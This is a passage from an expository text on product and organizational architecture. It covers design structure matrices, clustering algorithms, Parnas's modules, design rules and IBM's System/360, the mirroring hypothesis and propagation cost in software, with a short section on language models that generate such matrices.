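The same idea extends to whole projects. The *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* describes how Tyson Browning of Lockheed Martin simulated the preliminary design of an unmanned aircraft. He assigned each dependency a probability of causing rework and estimated how much of the task would be repeated. On average, the 14 activities took 141 days and cost $647,000. His cost estimates imply an average of about $614,000 for doing all the work once, so rework added about 5% to the cost. A planner can compare several task orders by simulating each one, but the rework probabilities are also estimates,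 so the comparison depends on how well people can judge them.

### Grouping tasks into units

Grouping, which engineers call clustering, is meant to keep most dependencies inside units without making the units too large. *Integration analysis of product architecture to support effective team co-location*, a thesis by Carlos Fernandez, measures this trade-off with a coordination cost. Thebeau used the same measure for the elevator. In its simplest form, each dependency inside a unit adds the number of elements in that unit to the total, and each dependency between units adds the number of elements in the whole matrix.

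On the booking site, dividing by layer leaves nine dependencies inside units of three tasks and cuts two, for a penalty of 9 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 39. Dividing by feature leaves four dependencies inside units and cuts seven, for a penalty of 4 × 3 + 7 × 6 = 54.

Tian-Li Yu, Ali Yassine and David Goldberg instead look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of the matrix. The description first lists the groups, as if each group were full of marks and the rest of the matrix were empty. It then lists the exceptions, meaning empty places inside groups and marks outside them. With n elements, each group and each membership takes log₂ n bits. Each exception takes 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, which give its row, column and type. The original method can weight these parts differently. With equal weights and six elements, a group or membership takes about 2.6 bits and an exception about 6.2.

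| Division of the booking site | Cut dependencies | Coordination cost | Exceptions | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By layer | 2 | 39 | 5 | 51.5 |
| By feature | 7 | 54 | 15 | 113.2 |
| Tables and Rules; Calendar, Form and Style; Messages on its own | 4 | 43 | 5 | 48.9 |
| All six together | 0 | 66 | 19 | 135.3 |
| All six separate | 11 | 66 | 11 | 67.9 |

The division by feature does poorly on both measures, and its description is longer than with no grouping at all. Coordination cost is lower when Messages is grouped with the server tasks, but the description is shorter when Messages, the interface between the two sides, belongs to neither group. Sequencing also produces this third division, because Tables and Rules form one loop and the three browser tasks form another. Since it does not have the lowest coordination cost, the best blocks for a schedule are not always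 the best units for a partition.

Neither measure accounts for the direction of a dependency. The centralized and dependent patterns that Rivkin and Siggelkow compared would get identical scores, although one produces the smoothest landscapes and the other the most rugged. Thebeau considered direction unimportant for deciding where interfaces should lie. Thebeau's cost measure also cannot show that two parts should be kept apart. The *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* describes a scale by Pimmler and Eppinger that can show this. It runs from +2 for parts that must be next to each other to −2 for parts that must not be.

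Six tasks can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and none scores better than the division by layer. Twenty tasks can be divided in about 52 trillion ways, and the elevator's 61 elements in more than 10^60, which is too many for any computer to check. No known method is sure to find the best grouping of a large matrix in reasonable time, so programs search only some of the possibilities.

Fernandez's algorithm starts with every element in its own group. It picks an element at random and calculates a bid from each group, which is higher the more strongly the element is linked to that group. Thebeau's settings also reduced the bids of large groups. The element usually joins the highest bidder if that lowers the total cost. The algorithm occasionally accepts a worse move to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. Thebeau found that these moves often left the final grouping worse than an earlier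 one, so he changed the program to save the best grouping it had found. *Recovery of Architecture Module Views using an Optimized Algorithm* (2017) applies this line of algorithms to software.

### Elements linked to almost everything

The algorithm picks elements at random, so two runs on the same matrix can produce different groups. Thebeau ran it ten times and compared each group with the most similar group in every other run. The similarity score for two groups is twice the number of elements they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. For example, a group of five and a group of four that share three elements score 6/9, or 0.67. The average score over the ten runs was only 0.60.

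Much of the disagreement came from a few elements with links throughout the elevator. Suppose a matrix has two groups of five elements, with every element depending on the other four in its group, and an 11th element that depends on and influences all ten others. The total cost is 390 if the 11th element joins the first group, 390 if it joins the second, and 420 if it stays on its own. Because the two groups tie, different runs of the algorithm may put the element in different groups. In the elevator, such elements also led the algorithm to group parts that had little to do with one another.

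Thebeau therefore removed these elements before grouping the others, and put them back at the edge of the matrix afterwards.

| Elevator matrix | Average likeness across ten runs |
|---|---|
| All dependencies weighted equally | 0.60 |
| Strong dependencies weighted 2, weak ones 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Travelling cables, service staff and passenger load removed | 0.73 |
| Power supplies and cab also removed | 0.78 |
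| Motion controller and safety system also removed | 0.84 |

Higher agreement means the grouping depends less on chance, but it does not show that the groups would make good engineering teams. Thebeau also chose which elements to remove after seeing which ones disturbed the grouping.

Someone still has to look after the removed elements. Thebeau suggests giving a system-wide element, such as the safety system, to a group not responsible for any component. Other elements can be split up. For example, each unit could have its own power supply, and the cab is a collection of parts that the matrix should have listed separately. Yu, Yassine and Goldberg handle such elements within the measure itself. Their description can label an element a "bus", meaning that it is linked to everything, and its links then no longer count as exceptions.

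### What firms learned from their matrices

At General Motors, the 34 tasks in the matrix fell into four blocks, and the company already had a team for each. The matrix showed that the engineers who planned the manufacturing process had to wait for dimensions that product designers released only at the end of their own work. Eppinger and colleagues concluded that this planning could start earlier if the designers passed on those dimensions sooner.

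The brake matrix had more than 100 parameters. Engineers could settle about a third of them roughly in order, starting from customer requirements, but more than 30 others formed one large loop, which included the slow work of building and testing prototypes. Many engineers asked for a copy of the matrix because nobody had drawn a picture of the whole process before.

A matrix for chip design at Intel contained several overlapping loops and a few marks far above the diagonal. Some of these marks represented lessons that came too late to change the current chip, so the developers saved those lessons for the next generation. In *Managing the Integration Problem in Concurrent Engineering*, McCord and Eppinger used matrices to work out which teams in a large project most need to coordinate.

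These cases include few measurements of time or money saved. The clearest figures come from two firms that developed nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors cars. One firm designed the casing, wiring and optics together, and needed five to ten rounds and up to six months before it could make tools for a working prototype. The other left the wiring out of the loop and accepted untidy wires in its first prototype. It needed two rounds and a few weeks, and Eppinger and colleagues report that its final quality was better. They attribute this partly to the casing and optics designers' basic knowledge of the wiring constraints, and partly to the ease of revising the wiring before the second prototype. Both firms had chosen their procedures before the researchers drew the matrices, so the comparison is evidence for taking a task out of a loop, but it does not show how much a firm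 gains by drawing a matrix.

### Matrices from language models

Language models may shorten the month of interviewing. *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix* (2023) describes a workflow in which a model answers questions about pairs of components. The workflow reproduced 357 of the 462 entries (77.3%) in a published matrix for a diesel engine.

That figure is hard to interpret because most entries in a typical matrix are empty. For a matrix with 111 elements and 6.8 influences on each, the top of both ranges that Rivkin and Siggelkow found, a blank copy would get about 94% of the entries right while missing every dependency. A planner therefore needs to know the model's recall, the share of real dependencies it found, and its precision, the share of reported dependencies that are real.

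Later work measures more than the share of correct entries. *Retrieving asymmetrical indirect links through large language models* uses precision and recall to test whether models can find indirect links, such as the path water takes between components. It prompts the model to say when it does not know. In *Auto-DSM Under the Lens*, Potters and Hofman (2026) compare generated matrices with human-checked ones. They score both single and repeated runs and account for how often a model declines to answer. Repeated runs can show that answers are unstable, but they will not uncover dependencies missing from the documents.

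Researchers have also used language models for the next step, rearranging the matrix. *Large Language Models for Design Structure Matrix Optimization* (2025) treats this as a search problem for the model. *Design structure matrix modularization with large language models* reports difficulties with grouping the elements of more complex matrices. It attributes them to the model's knowledge of what components do, which can conflict with the goal of grouping them by their recorded dependencies. Parts that serve the same function may seem to belong together even when they depend mostly on other parts, as with the division of the booking site by feature.

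## Removing dependencies by fixing interfaces in advance

Clustering searches a given matrix for the best boundaries between units. Designers can also choose the boundaries first and then change the matrix, by settling in advance the decisions that would otherwise make the units depend on each other.

### One program, divided in two ways

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a program that produces a keyword-in-context (KWIC) index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. For example, "Design of bridges" also yields "of bridges Design" and "bridges Design of". The program prints all these circular shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can find the title under any of its words.

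Parnas expected most programmers to make each processing step a module. Input reads the lines and packs their characters into memory, four to a machine word. Circular Shift builds a table of where each shift starts. Alphabetizing sorts that table, and Output prints the result. A fifth module, Master Control, runs the other four in sequence. Because the modules share tables in memory, each module's programmer must know the layout of tables that other modules produce.

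Parnas's alternative begins with a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change. Each module contains one such decision, and programmers working on other modules do not need to know it. Parnas called this information hiding. In this version, a module called Line Storage holds the text, and other modules reach it only through functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns the cth character of the wth word in line r. The Circular Shifter offers a similar function for the shifts, and other modules call it the same way whether the program has stored the shifts or computes them on demand.

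The table shows which modules programmers would have to change for five modifications that Parnas considered.

| Modification | Division by processing step | Division by design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a new input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line Storage |
| Store one character per machine word instead of four | Every module | Line Storage |
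| Write out the shifts instead of recording where they start | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

When the modules follow the processing steps, they all use the packed text directly, so a new packing format affects them all. With Line Storage, only the code behind functions such as CHAR changes, and the other modules call those functions as before. The last modification involves a dependency on timing. In the division by step, Output works only if the sorted table is complete before it starts. In the division by decision, Output retrieves the ith entry, and the timing of the sorting doesn't matter.

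Both divisions could produce the same running program. They differ in what people must know to write and change it, and in how soon they can work separately. In the division by step, the groups must first design the shared tables together, which Parnas considered a major part of the job. In the division by decision, they mainly need to agree on each function's name and the number and types of its parameters.

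Parnas argues from a small example, a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he reports no measurements of time or errors. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) later represented the KWIC program with design structure matrices and valued the designs with methods from finance. Their results were consistent with Parnas's conclusions.

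Which division is better still depends on the changes one expects. Suppose the index must also print a page number after each title. In the division by step, Input could store the page numbers in an extra table and Output could look them up by line number, so two modules would change. In the division by decision, Line Storage would probably need new functions as well. The division by decision also runs more slowly because it calls a function for every character, unless a tool copies the function's code to the places that use it. Parnas proposed such a tool, and many compilers now do this automatically.

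### Design rules

Baldwin and Clark applied the same idea to computer hardware and whole computer systems in their book *Design Rules* (2000). A design rule is a decision that many other decisions depend on. Someone makes it early, announces it to everyone and then treats it as fixed. In *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007), Lenfle and Baldwin explain that the rules must specify the product's architecture, the interfaces between modules, and the tests for choosing and combining modules.

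In the thermometer project, the casing and the circuit board depended on each other. Suppose the firm fixes the board's outline and screw-hole positions before either designer starts.

```
Before                    After

         Casing Board              Rule Casing Board
Casing     -      x       Rule      -     .      .
Board      x      -       Casing    x     -      .
                          Board     x     .      -
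```

There are still two marks, but the loop is gone because both designs depend on the rule and the rule depends on neither. With more than two modules, the number of marks can fall too. Five modules that all depend on one another have 20 dependencies. If a single rule can replace all of these, there are only five, one for each module's dependence on the rule.

When the firm only guessed the board's size, the loop took seven weeks on average, and the board's designer could still overturn the guess. With a rule, both designers must follow it even if a larger board would turn out to be better, but they can work at the same time. They finish in the four weeks the board takes, plus the time needed to choose the outline.

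On a larger scale, design rules produce something like Rivkin and Siggelkow's centralized pattern, which had the fewest local peaks. Lenfle and Baldwin describe three stages of a project with design rules: defining the rules, working independently on the modules, and integrating and testing the system.

Fixed rules also let a firm improve a product one module at a time. Suppose a redesign changes the product's value by a normally distributed amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the firm keeps the old design if the new one is worse. If the firm can only accept or reject the redesign as a whole, the expected gain is about 0.4σ. Now spread the same uncertainty evenly over M independent modules, so that each has a standard deviation of σ/√M. The firm can keep the modules that improved and reject the others, which gives

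expected gain = M × 0.4σ/√M = 0.4σ√M

With 25 modules, the gain is five times as large as with one. Lenfle and Baldwin report a thought experiment from *Design Rules* in which going from one module to 25 could make a system 25 times as valuable. This figure is larger because it also includes the value of trying several versions of each module. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) consider the investment in a modular architecture justified if the gains exceed the cost of creating it.

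### IBM's System/360

In the early 1960s, IBM's first six lines of transistorized computers used incompatible software. IBM says that anyone who bought a new computer system had to scrap their programs and start again. According to the Computer History Museum's *Re-Imagining the Computer*, a task force met in 1961 and after two months proposed replacing all of IBM's products with a single line.

IBM announced the result, System/360, in 1964. A program written for one model could run on any other. According to the website History of Computer Communications, all six initial models had common input and output interfaces and used eight-bit bytes. Lenfle and Baldwin call System/360 the first computer system with a "truly modular" architecture.

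The project cost more than $5 billion, according to *A look at IBM S/360 core memory* (2019). IBM's engineers had planned the operating system for machines with 16 kilobytes of memory, but it outgrew that target and nearly derailed the project. IBM also stopped developing its six existing lines. O'Reilly's *Case Study* of the architecture, a chapter from *The Design of Design*, calls this the boldest decision, because rivals could offer IBM's customers computers compatible with the abandoned lines. Lenfle and Baldwin write that IBM nearly failed at several points and succeeded only because key managers and engineers intervened.

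System/360 succeeded, but its interfaces also helped IBM's competitors. The 2311 disk drive connected to the computer through a standard interface, which, according to the Computer History Museum, gave rise to an industry of "plug-compatible" drive makers, including Memorex and Control Data. Many IBM engineers who knew the design rules left for other companies, which used their knowledge to develop compatible products. Baldwin and Clark count more than 200 firms that had entered the computer industry by 1980, and about 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. The timing fits their view that modular design broke up the industry, but we cannot separate the effect of the design rules from that of growing demand or cheaper electronics by studying only one industry.

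### What a rule costs

Someone has to choose a rule before the work has shown what it should be, and the same is true of the contracts that developers write for coding agents before any code exists. Suppose the thermometer's board outline proves unworkable with probability q, and the firm discovers this only after four weeks, then has to work through the seven-week loop. The expected time is 4 + 7q weeks, so the rule saves time only if q is below 3/7, or about 43%. If choosing the outline takes an extra week, the limit falls to 2/7, or about 29%.

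A workable design rule can still exclude the best design. In the version of the booking site where hourly slots with slot lookup scored eight points and exact times with an overlap check scored ten, a rule fixing either way of recording times would stop the two programmers from making incompatible choices. But if the rule required hourly slots, they couldn't reach the better design without breaking it. In Frenken and Mendritzki's model, the designer avoids this loss by trying every setting of the standards in turn, though IBM could hardly have done that with a $5 billion product line.

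Parnas found a smaller mistake of this kind in his own design. He had specified in the interface the order in which the Circular Shifter listed the shifts, which the other modules did not need to know. This ruled out a program in which the Circular Shifter produces the shifts in alphabetical order and the Alphabetizer has nothing to do.

A rule also leaves in place any dependencies it does not cover. The board's outline determines whether it fits the casing, but not how heat moves between them. Suppose the board's designer chooses a component that runs warm, and the casing's designer seals the casing to keep out water. Both have followed the rule, but the trapped heat makes the thermometer read two degrees too high. The designers might have noticed the problem while passing designs back and forth, but the rule gave them less reason to talk. The timing links between the Itanium's modules were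 hidden in the same way.

### Modularizing too early

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, call undiscovered dependencies "latent interdependencies". They warn that modularizing a system too early misses them, which harms performance and can make the whole system fail. They describe modularization as a long learning process and cite MacDuffie's argument that managers cannot simply order it. Designers must chart the dependencies and find their causes before they can decide which ones to remove and write architecture, interface and test rules to remove them.

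The history of computers fits this account. Lenfle and Baldwin note that the first computers were not modular, and engineers had to learn a lot about components and how to make them before they could consider modular designs. They needed to know which interactions they could restrict without harming the whole system. IBM had already built several generations of computers when it designed System/360, and it still ran into serious trouble.

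Engineers can start fixing rules before they understand every dependency. The instrument-cluster firm that left the wiring out of its design loop managed with a basic knowledge of the wiring constraints. A firm can fix rules for the connections it understands and keep poorly understood ones inside a single unit. It can also put rough versions of the modules together early to expose missed dependencies before people build much on them.

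Good design rules can also become obsolete as people learn more, and a product's dependencies can change after its makers have fixed the interfaces. *Making Design Rules* describes a radical innovation in tyre manufacturing in which new engineering knowledge led to new design rules. The manufacturer had to adapt both the product and the organization that made it.

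## The mirroring hypothesis and the evidence across industries

When a design rule settles a decision in advance, two designers don't need to discuss it. Without such a rule, people whose tasks depend on each other have to settle the decision together, so the mirroring hypothesis predicts ties between them. Colfer and Baldwin count three kinds of tie: communicating, working in the same location, and working for the same firm.

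### Matching two matrices

In Colfer and Baldwin's example, Alice does Task 1, Bob does Task 2 and Carol does Task 3. Task 2 depends on Task 1, and there are no other dependencies.

```
Dependencies in the work      Ties between people

         1   2   3                    Alice  Bob  Carol
Task 1   -   .   .            Alice     -     .     .
Task 2   x   -   .            Bob       x     -     .
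Task 3   .   .   -            Carol     .     .     -
```

The mark on the right stands for a tie between Alice and Bob. Mirroring is perfect here because both matrices have marks in the same cells. It would be imperfect if Alice and Bob never spoke, or if Carol attended all their meetings. In a larger system, mirroring means that ties are dense within modules and sparse between them.

The descriptive form of the hypothesis is that ties and dependencies tend to coincide. The normative form is that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones perform poorly. Either could be true without the other. For example, firms might mirror the work out of habit and gain nothing.

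To test the descriptive form, researchers have to measure the dependencies and the ties separately. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* (Cabigiosu and Camuffo, 2012) reports such measurements for 100 components and supply relationships at three firms in the air-conditioning industry. The firms and their suppliers shared less information about loosely coupled components, as the hypothesis predicts, as long as the product's architecture was stable.

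### Thompson and Conway

Thompson argued in 1967 that an organization's structure should follow from its work. Because people can handle only so much information, those whose tasks depend most on one another should form a group and work in the same place. If there are too many of them to communicate well, the most interdependent should form small groups, which then join into larger ones. Thompson also expected more conflict where people depend more on one another, and the resulting hierarchy gives them someone to settle it. Raveendran and colleagues explain that people who only pool their results can coordinate through rules and procedures, while people who need each other's output must keep adjusting to each other. Thompson wanted to keep this adjustment inside units because it is the most demanding kind of coordination.

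The computer programmer Melvin Conway derived the structure of a system from the structure of the organization that designed it. His article *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, begins with the premise that some group designed each part of a system. If two parts interact, their designers must have negotiated an interface, and if the parts do not interact, there was nothing to negotiate. The connections between the parts therefore match the connections between the groups, except that one group may have designed several parts. In Conway's example, a research organization assigned eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a machine. Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

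Conway recalls that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis, and the proof has gaps. Designers can connect two parts without negotiating if someone else has already published the interface. The makers of plug-compatible disk drives, for example, could connect their products to IBM's computers without IBM's cooperation. Groups may also talk for other reasons, even when their parts do not interact.

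Conway's argument is more convincing as a claim about limits. He wrote that once a design team has a structure, it cannot effectively pursue some designs because the necessary lines of communication do not exist. Similarly, in Marengo and Dosi's models, a search cannot reach some solutions unless one unit controls several decisions together. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, also write that a firm's communication patterns and problem-solving routines constrain where it looks for new solutions.

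Thompson and Conway apparently did not know of each other's work. Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars still tend to treat dependencies as fixed and the organization as something they can design, while engineers tend to do the reverse. People can change both, though doing so takes effort.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce attention. Conway noted that the number of possible lines of communication is about half the square of the number of people. For the 500 people who worked on Intel's Itanium, that is nearly 125,000 pairs, far more than anyone could maintain. Mirroring puts communication ties where problems are most likely to arise. Nobody has to plan this, because people who keep running into shared problems start talking to each other and let unneeded contacts lapse. On this account, a system simple enough for people to grasp as a whole does not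 need mirroring.

### Dependencies that need no tie

Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, distinguish interdependence between tasks from interdependence between people. They argue that people who depend on each other may not need to exchange information unless one must predict what the other will do in order to choose well, a situation they call epistemic interdependence.

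On the booking site, the browser pages are useless without the server, but the two programmers have to guess or ask about each other's choices only until the message format is fixed.

Colfer and Baldwin apply the mirroring hypothesis only to dependencies of this kind. This restriction makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, because any dependency without a tie can be explained by saying that nobody needed to predict anything. A fair test would have to establish who needs to predict whose actions before checking who communicates with whom.

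### A review of 142 studies

Colfer and Baldwin began their review in 2009 by searching 19 journals for terms such as "modularity" and "product architecture" combined with "division of labor", "organizational structure" or "industry structure". They also searched a computing database, followed up references and added works they already knew. They dropped studies that lacked the data to compare dependencies with ties, which left 103. A second search through references in 2015 added 39 more.

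Of the 142 studies, 68 were descriptive and 74 normative. Colfer and Baldwin classified each descriptive study by whether it found a high, partial or no correlation between dependencies and ties. The 50 descriptive studies of firms and industries gave these results:

| Subject of the studies | Mirrored | Partially mirrored | Unmirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
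| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |

The other 18 descriptive studies looked at open collaborative projects, mostly in software, and ten of them found no mirroring. Including all 18 lowers the share of fully mirrored cases to 40 of 68, or 59%.

In all seven industry studies, the industry split into more specialized firms after a more modular product architecture appeared, as the computer industry did after System/360. One of the normative studies describes the reverse, in which the bicycle-parts maker Shimano introduced an integrated drive train that worked better than separately made parts, and the specialist firms left the market.

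The normative studies compared ways of organizing by their results. For firms and industries, the counts were as follows:

| Organization | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

These add up to 70, but the article prints a total of 64, which leaves out the six mirrored organizations that performed poorly. Adding the four normative studies of open projects to the 70 gives the correct total of 74.

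Mirrored organizations performed well in 21 of 27 cases (78%) and unmirrored ones in 13 of 23 (57%). The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few cases it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 78% is hardly above the 77% for all 70 cases. No partially mirrored organization performed poorly. In most of these organizations, firms kept knowledge or communication that reached beyond their own tasks. Colfer and Baldwin suspect that the review found no poor performers among them because researchers often choose successful firms to study, so we cannot tell from the review how many firms tried the same approach and failed.

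The ten unmirrored organizations that performed poorly had all modularized too early, dividing themselves to suit a product that they wrongly believed was modular. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford and other car makers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and, according to a 2013 study by John Paul MacDuffie, seemed to be succeeding. These cases support the normative claim, but they also show that managers can create a mismatch while trying to mirror the product. Five of the six mirrored organizations that performed poorly fitted the existing product so well that they missed innovations that changed its architecture.

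### How far the counts can be trusted

The sample is broad but uneven. Software accounts for 39 studies, cars for 19, semiconductors for 15 and healthcare for one. The first three make up about half of the total. Searching for words like "modularity" mostly finds studies by researchers who already think of the work in terms of modules.

Colfer and Baldwin coded the studies themselves, including some that Baldwin had co-written. They counted every study equally, so a statistical analysis of many components has the same weight as either of the two memoirs in which a chief architect describes one project. The 70% is therefore a share of studies and doesn't measure how closely ties match dependencies in a typical firm.

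A correlation also cannot show whether Thompson or Conway was right about the direction of cause and effect. The industry studies do show that the architecture changed before the industry did, but an industry that stayed the same after its product became modular would probably attract less research. Influence in the other direction is also possible, and *Towards a Reverse Mirroring Hypothesis* proposes that firms choose product architectures to suit the organization they want.

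In a rival review, *Product and Organizational Modularity* (2017), Sorkun and Furlan examined the narrower question of whether modular products lead to modular organizations. An earlier version in Sorkun's thesis, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Product Modularity and Organizational Modularity* (2016), classified 26 of 83 papers as supporting the hypothesis and 57 as critical of it. Of the 65 empirical papers, only 19 (29%) were supportive. In Colfer and Baldwin's review, 66 of the 120 studies of firms and industries (55%) fully support one form of the hypothesis or the other, so a majority support it even if every partial result is counted against it.

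The reviewers disagree partly because they look at different kinds of ties. Both reviews include a 2003 study by Juliana Mikkola of how Chrysler and a supplier developed windscreen wipers for a Jeep. Chrysler first relied on written interface specifications, but the supplier misunderstood some of them and the design failed. A second attempt, with frequent meetings and daily phone calls, succeeded. Sorkun lists the study as support for mirroring, whereas Colfer and Baldwin use it as an example of firms working together successfully without mirroring. The second attempt was mirrored in terms of communication, because engineers with interdependent tasks talked every day, but not in terms of employment, because they worked for different firms.

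Ties can also have causes unrelated to the design. Car makers may want suppliers nearby to save on transport, even when the parts are modular. Sorkun and Furlan use six conditions to explain when mirroring fails, including transport costs, complex or innovative product architectures, and components whose technologies change at different rates. The thesis version found no significant difference in industries or measures between supportive and critical papers, but with 26 supportive and 57 critical papers, it could easily have missed one. Studies of the car industry made up 31% of the supportive papers and 46% of the critical ones.

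### Later studies and simulations

Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, still judged the empirical support to be inconsistent, for unexplained reasons. Research since then has looked at when mirroring occurs. Burton and Galvin (2022), in *Modularity, value and exceptions to the mirroring hypothesis*, studied British pensions, a type of service industry that is scarce in the 2016 sample. As regulation changed, the structures of products, firms and the industry corresponded in some periods but not in others. In a case study of car electronics, Azoulay (2023) found that Renault mirrored selectively, which allowed it to work with new partners.

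Simulations suggest that the value of mirroring depends on the product. Querbes and Frenken (2018) used an NK model in *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”* and found that perfectly mirrored organizations did well only for products with many components and low complexity, while imperfectly mirrored ones did better for products with few components and high complexity.

In *Organizing for Software Product Development* (2025), Hahn, Zhou and colleagues used the NK model to compare two kinds of software team. Component teams each look after a part of the system, as in the booking site's division by layer. Feature teams each look after something customers want, as in its division by feature. Hahn and colleagues treat both as forms of mirroring, because customers' needs can depend on one another just as parts of the code can. A matrix of technical dependencies, like the one for the booking site,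 shows only the dependencies that component teams mirror.

Each kind of team was limited mainly by the complexity of whatever it mirrored, but component teams were also sensitive to complexity in customers' needs. Frequent coordination between teams could substitute for mirroring, and it helped component teams more. If the same holds for real teams, the booking site's programmers could make up for a poor division of work by talking more often, though this would take time that a better division would have saved.

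## Tests of mirroring in software

Mirroring is easier to test in software than in most other products. Researchers can extract the dependencies from the code. Version-control systems record who changed which file and when, and mailing lists and comments on bug reports show who talked to whom. Researchers have used this data to ask whether programs resemble the organizations that write them, and whether a closer match makes for better software.

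### Propagation cost

To compare whole programs, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak needed one number to measure how tightly a program's files are connected. If a function in file A calls a function in file B, they count A as dependent on B, because a change to B may affect A. They also count indirect dependencies, because a change can spread along a chain of files.

Suppose a small invoicing program has four files. Menu calls Invoice, Invoice calls Prices, and Prices calls Storage.

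```
            One step      Two steps     Three steps   All dependencies
            M I P S       M I P S       M I P S       M I P S
Menu        . x . .       . . x .       . . . x       x x x x
Invoice     . . x .       . . . x       . . . .       . x x x
Prices      . . . x       . . . .       . . . .       . . x x
Storage     . . . .       . . . .       . . . .       . . . x
```

The two middle tables come from multiplying the dependency matrix by itself. The table on the right combines them with the original matrix and also counts each file as dependent on itself. Propagation cost is the share of cells filled in that final table, here 10 of 16, or 62.5%. A change to Storage could affect all four files, while a change to Menu could affect only Menu. On average, a change to one file could affect 2.5 of the four.

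Programs with the same number of direct calls can have very different propagation costs. If Menu, Invoice and Prices each called only Storage, there would still be three calls, but propagation cost would be 7/16, or about 44%. Adding one call to the original program, from Storage to Menu, would close the chain into a loop and raise propagation cost to 100%.

Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread, which may be much further than changes usually spread. In Parnas's index program, other modules called Line Storage constantly, yet a programmer could change how it stored the text without affecting any of them. Propagation cost counts those calls the same way as any other dependency.

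### Matched pairs of programs

If Conway was right that systems copy the structure of the organizations that design them, scattered volunteers should write more loosely connected programs than a small team in one office. MacCormack and colleagues tested this on five kinds of software by pairing each open-source program with one of similar function, and where possible similar size, written by a close-knit team. For example, they paired GnuCash with MyBooks. The GnuCash credits list 138 contributors, whose email addresses point to 76 organizations in 27 countries, while a "handful" of programmers at one location wrote the version of MyBooks in the sample.

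| Software | Loosely coupled organization | Propagation cost | Tightly coupled organization | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.74% | MyBooks | 47.14% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.25% | StarWriter | 41.77% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.62% | StarCalc | 54.31% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.18% | Solaris | 22.59% | 3.1 |
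| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.21% | XNU | 24.83% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 11.30% | Berkeley DB | 43.23% | 3.8 |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair. The abstract of the published article gives the largest difference as a factor of six. The accepted manuscript gives a factor of eight, but no pair in its table differs by that much.

The number of direct dependencies explains little of the gap. XNU, part of Apple's Mac operating system, has 0.7% of all possible direct dependencies, and the Linux version of similar size has 0.6%. Yet a change to an average file could reach about 247 of XNU's 994 files, compared with about 74 of Linux's 1,032. StarCalc has a lower density of direct dependencies than Gnumeric but more than twice its propagation cost.

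Gnumeric's propagation cost is unusually high among the open-source programs. One person had made almost 40% of the changes to it, and four people about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost is below 1%, the four most active people had made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that Gnumeric's organization was not loosely coupled, so its high propagation cost fits the hypothesis. But they looked for this explanation only after seeing the anomaly. They also mention that Gnumeric's tangled design may have put volunteers off. The number of contributors fell from more than 50 a year to between 10 and 15.

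### Why else might open-source programs be more modular?

If tangled code drives volunteers away, that alone could produce the pattern. Volunteers choose among many projects, and they can contribute most easily where they need to understand only a small part of the code. Projects with tangled code would therefore stay small and be left out of the sample, which included only widely used open-source programs with at least 300 files. Modular programs would attract large, scattered communities, which need not have made them modular.

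Developers may also have had different aims. A firm may accept extra dependencies to make its program faster, while the leader of an open project may keep the parts separate so that strangers can help. MacCormack and colleagues think that deliberate choices and gradual adaptation to the organization probably both play a part.

Age is another possible explanation, because open projects often start when a type of software is already mature and their designers can learn from earlier products. The MyBooks version dates from the early 1990s, whereas GnuCash began in 1997. MacCormack and colleagues respond by pointing to Linux and Solaris, which appeared in 1991 and 1992 and both drew on the older Unix system. Age can hardly explain the threefold difference between those two, though it may have contributed to the sixfold difference between GnuCash and MyBooks.

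Firms rarely let outsiders see their code, which limited the choice of pairs. If organization made no difference, the probability of the open-source program being more modular in all five product types would be 1/32, or about 3%. But this assumes the five comparisons are independent, and StarWriter and StarCalc are part of the same German firm's office suite. Counting them as one raises the probability to 1/16, or about 6%. MySQL is also an awkward example of a loosely coupled organization. Its 60 developers lived in 25 countries, but a Swedish company sponsored it.

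The pairs are good evidence that a program's function does not determine its architecture. They cannot show which feature of an organization matters, because the two kinds of organization differ in goals, membership, authority and location. The pairs also compare only overall levels of coupling. To see whether particular ties match particular dependencies, researchers need both matrices for the same project.

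### A jet engine, component by component

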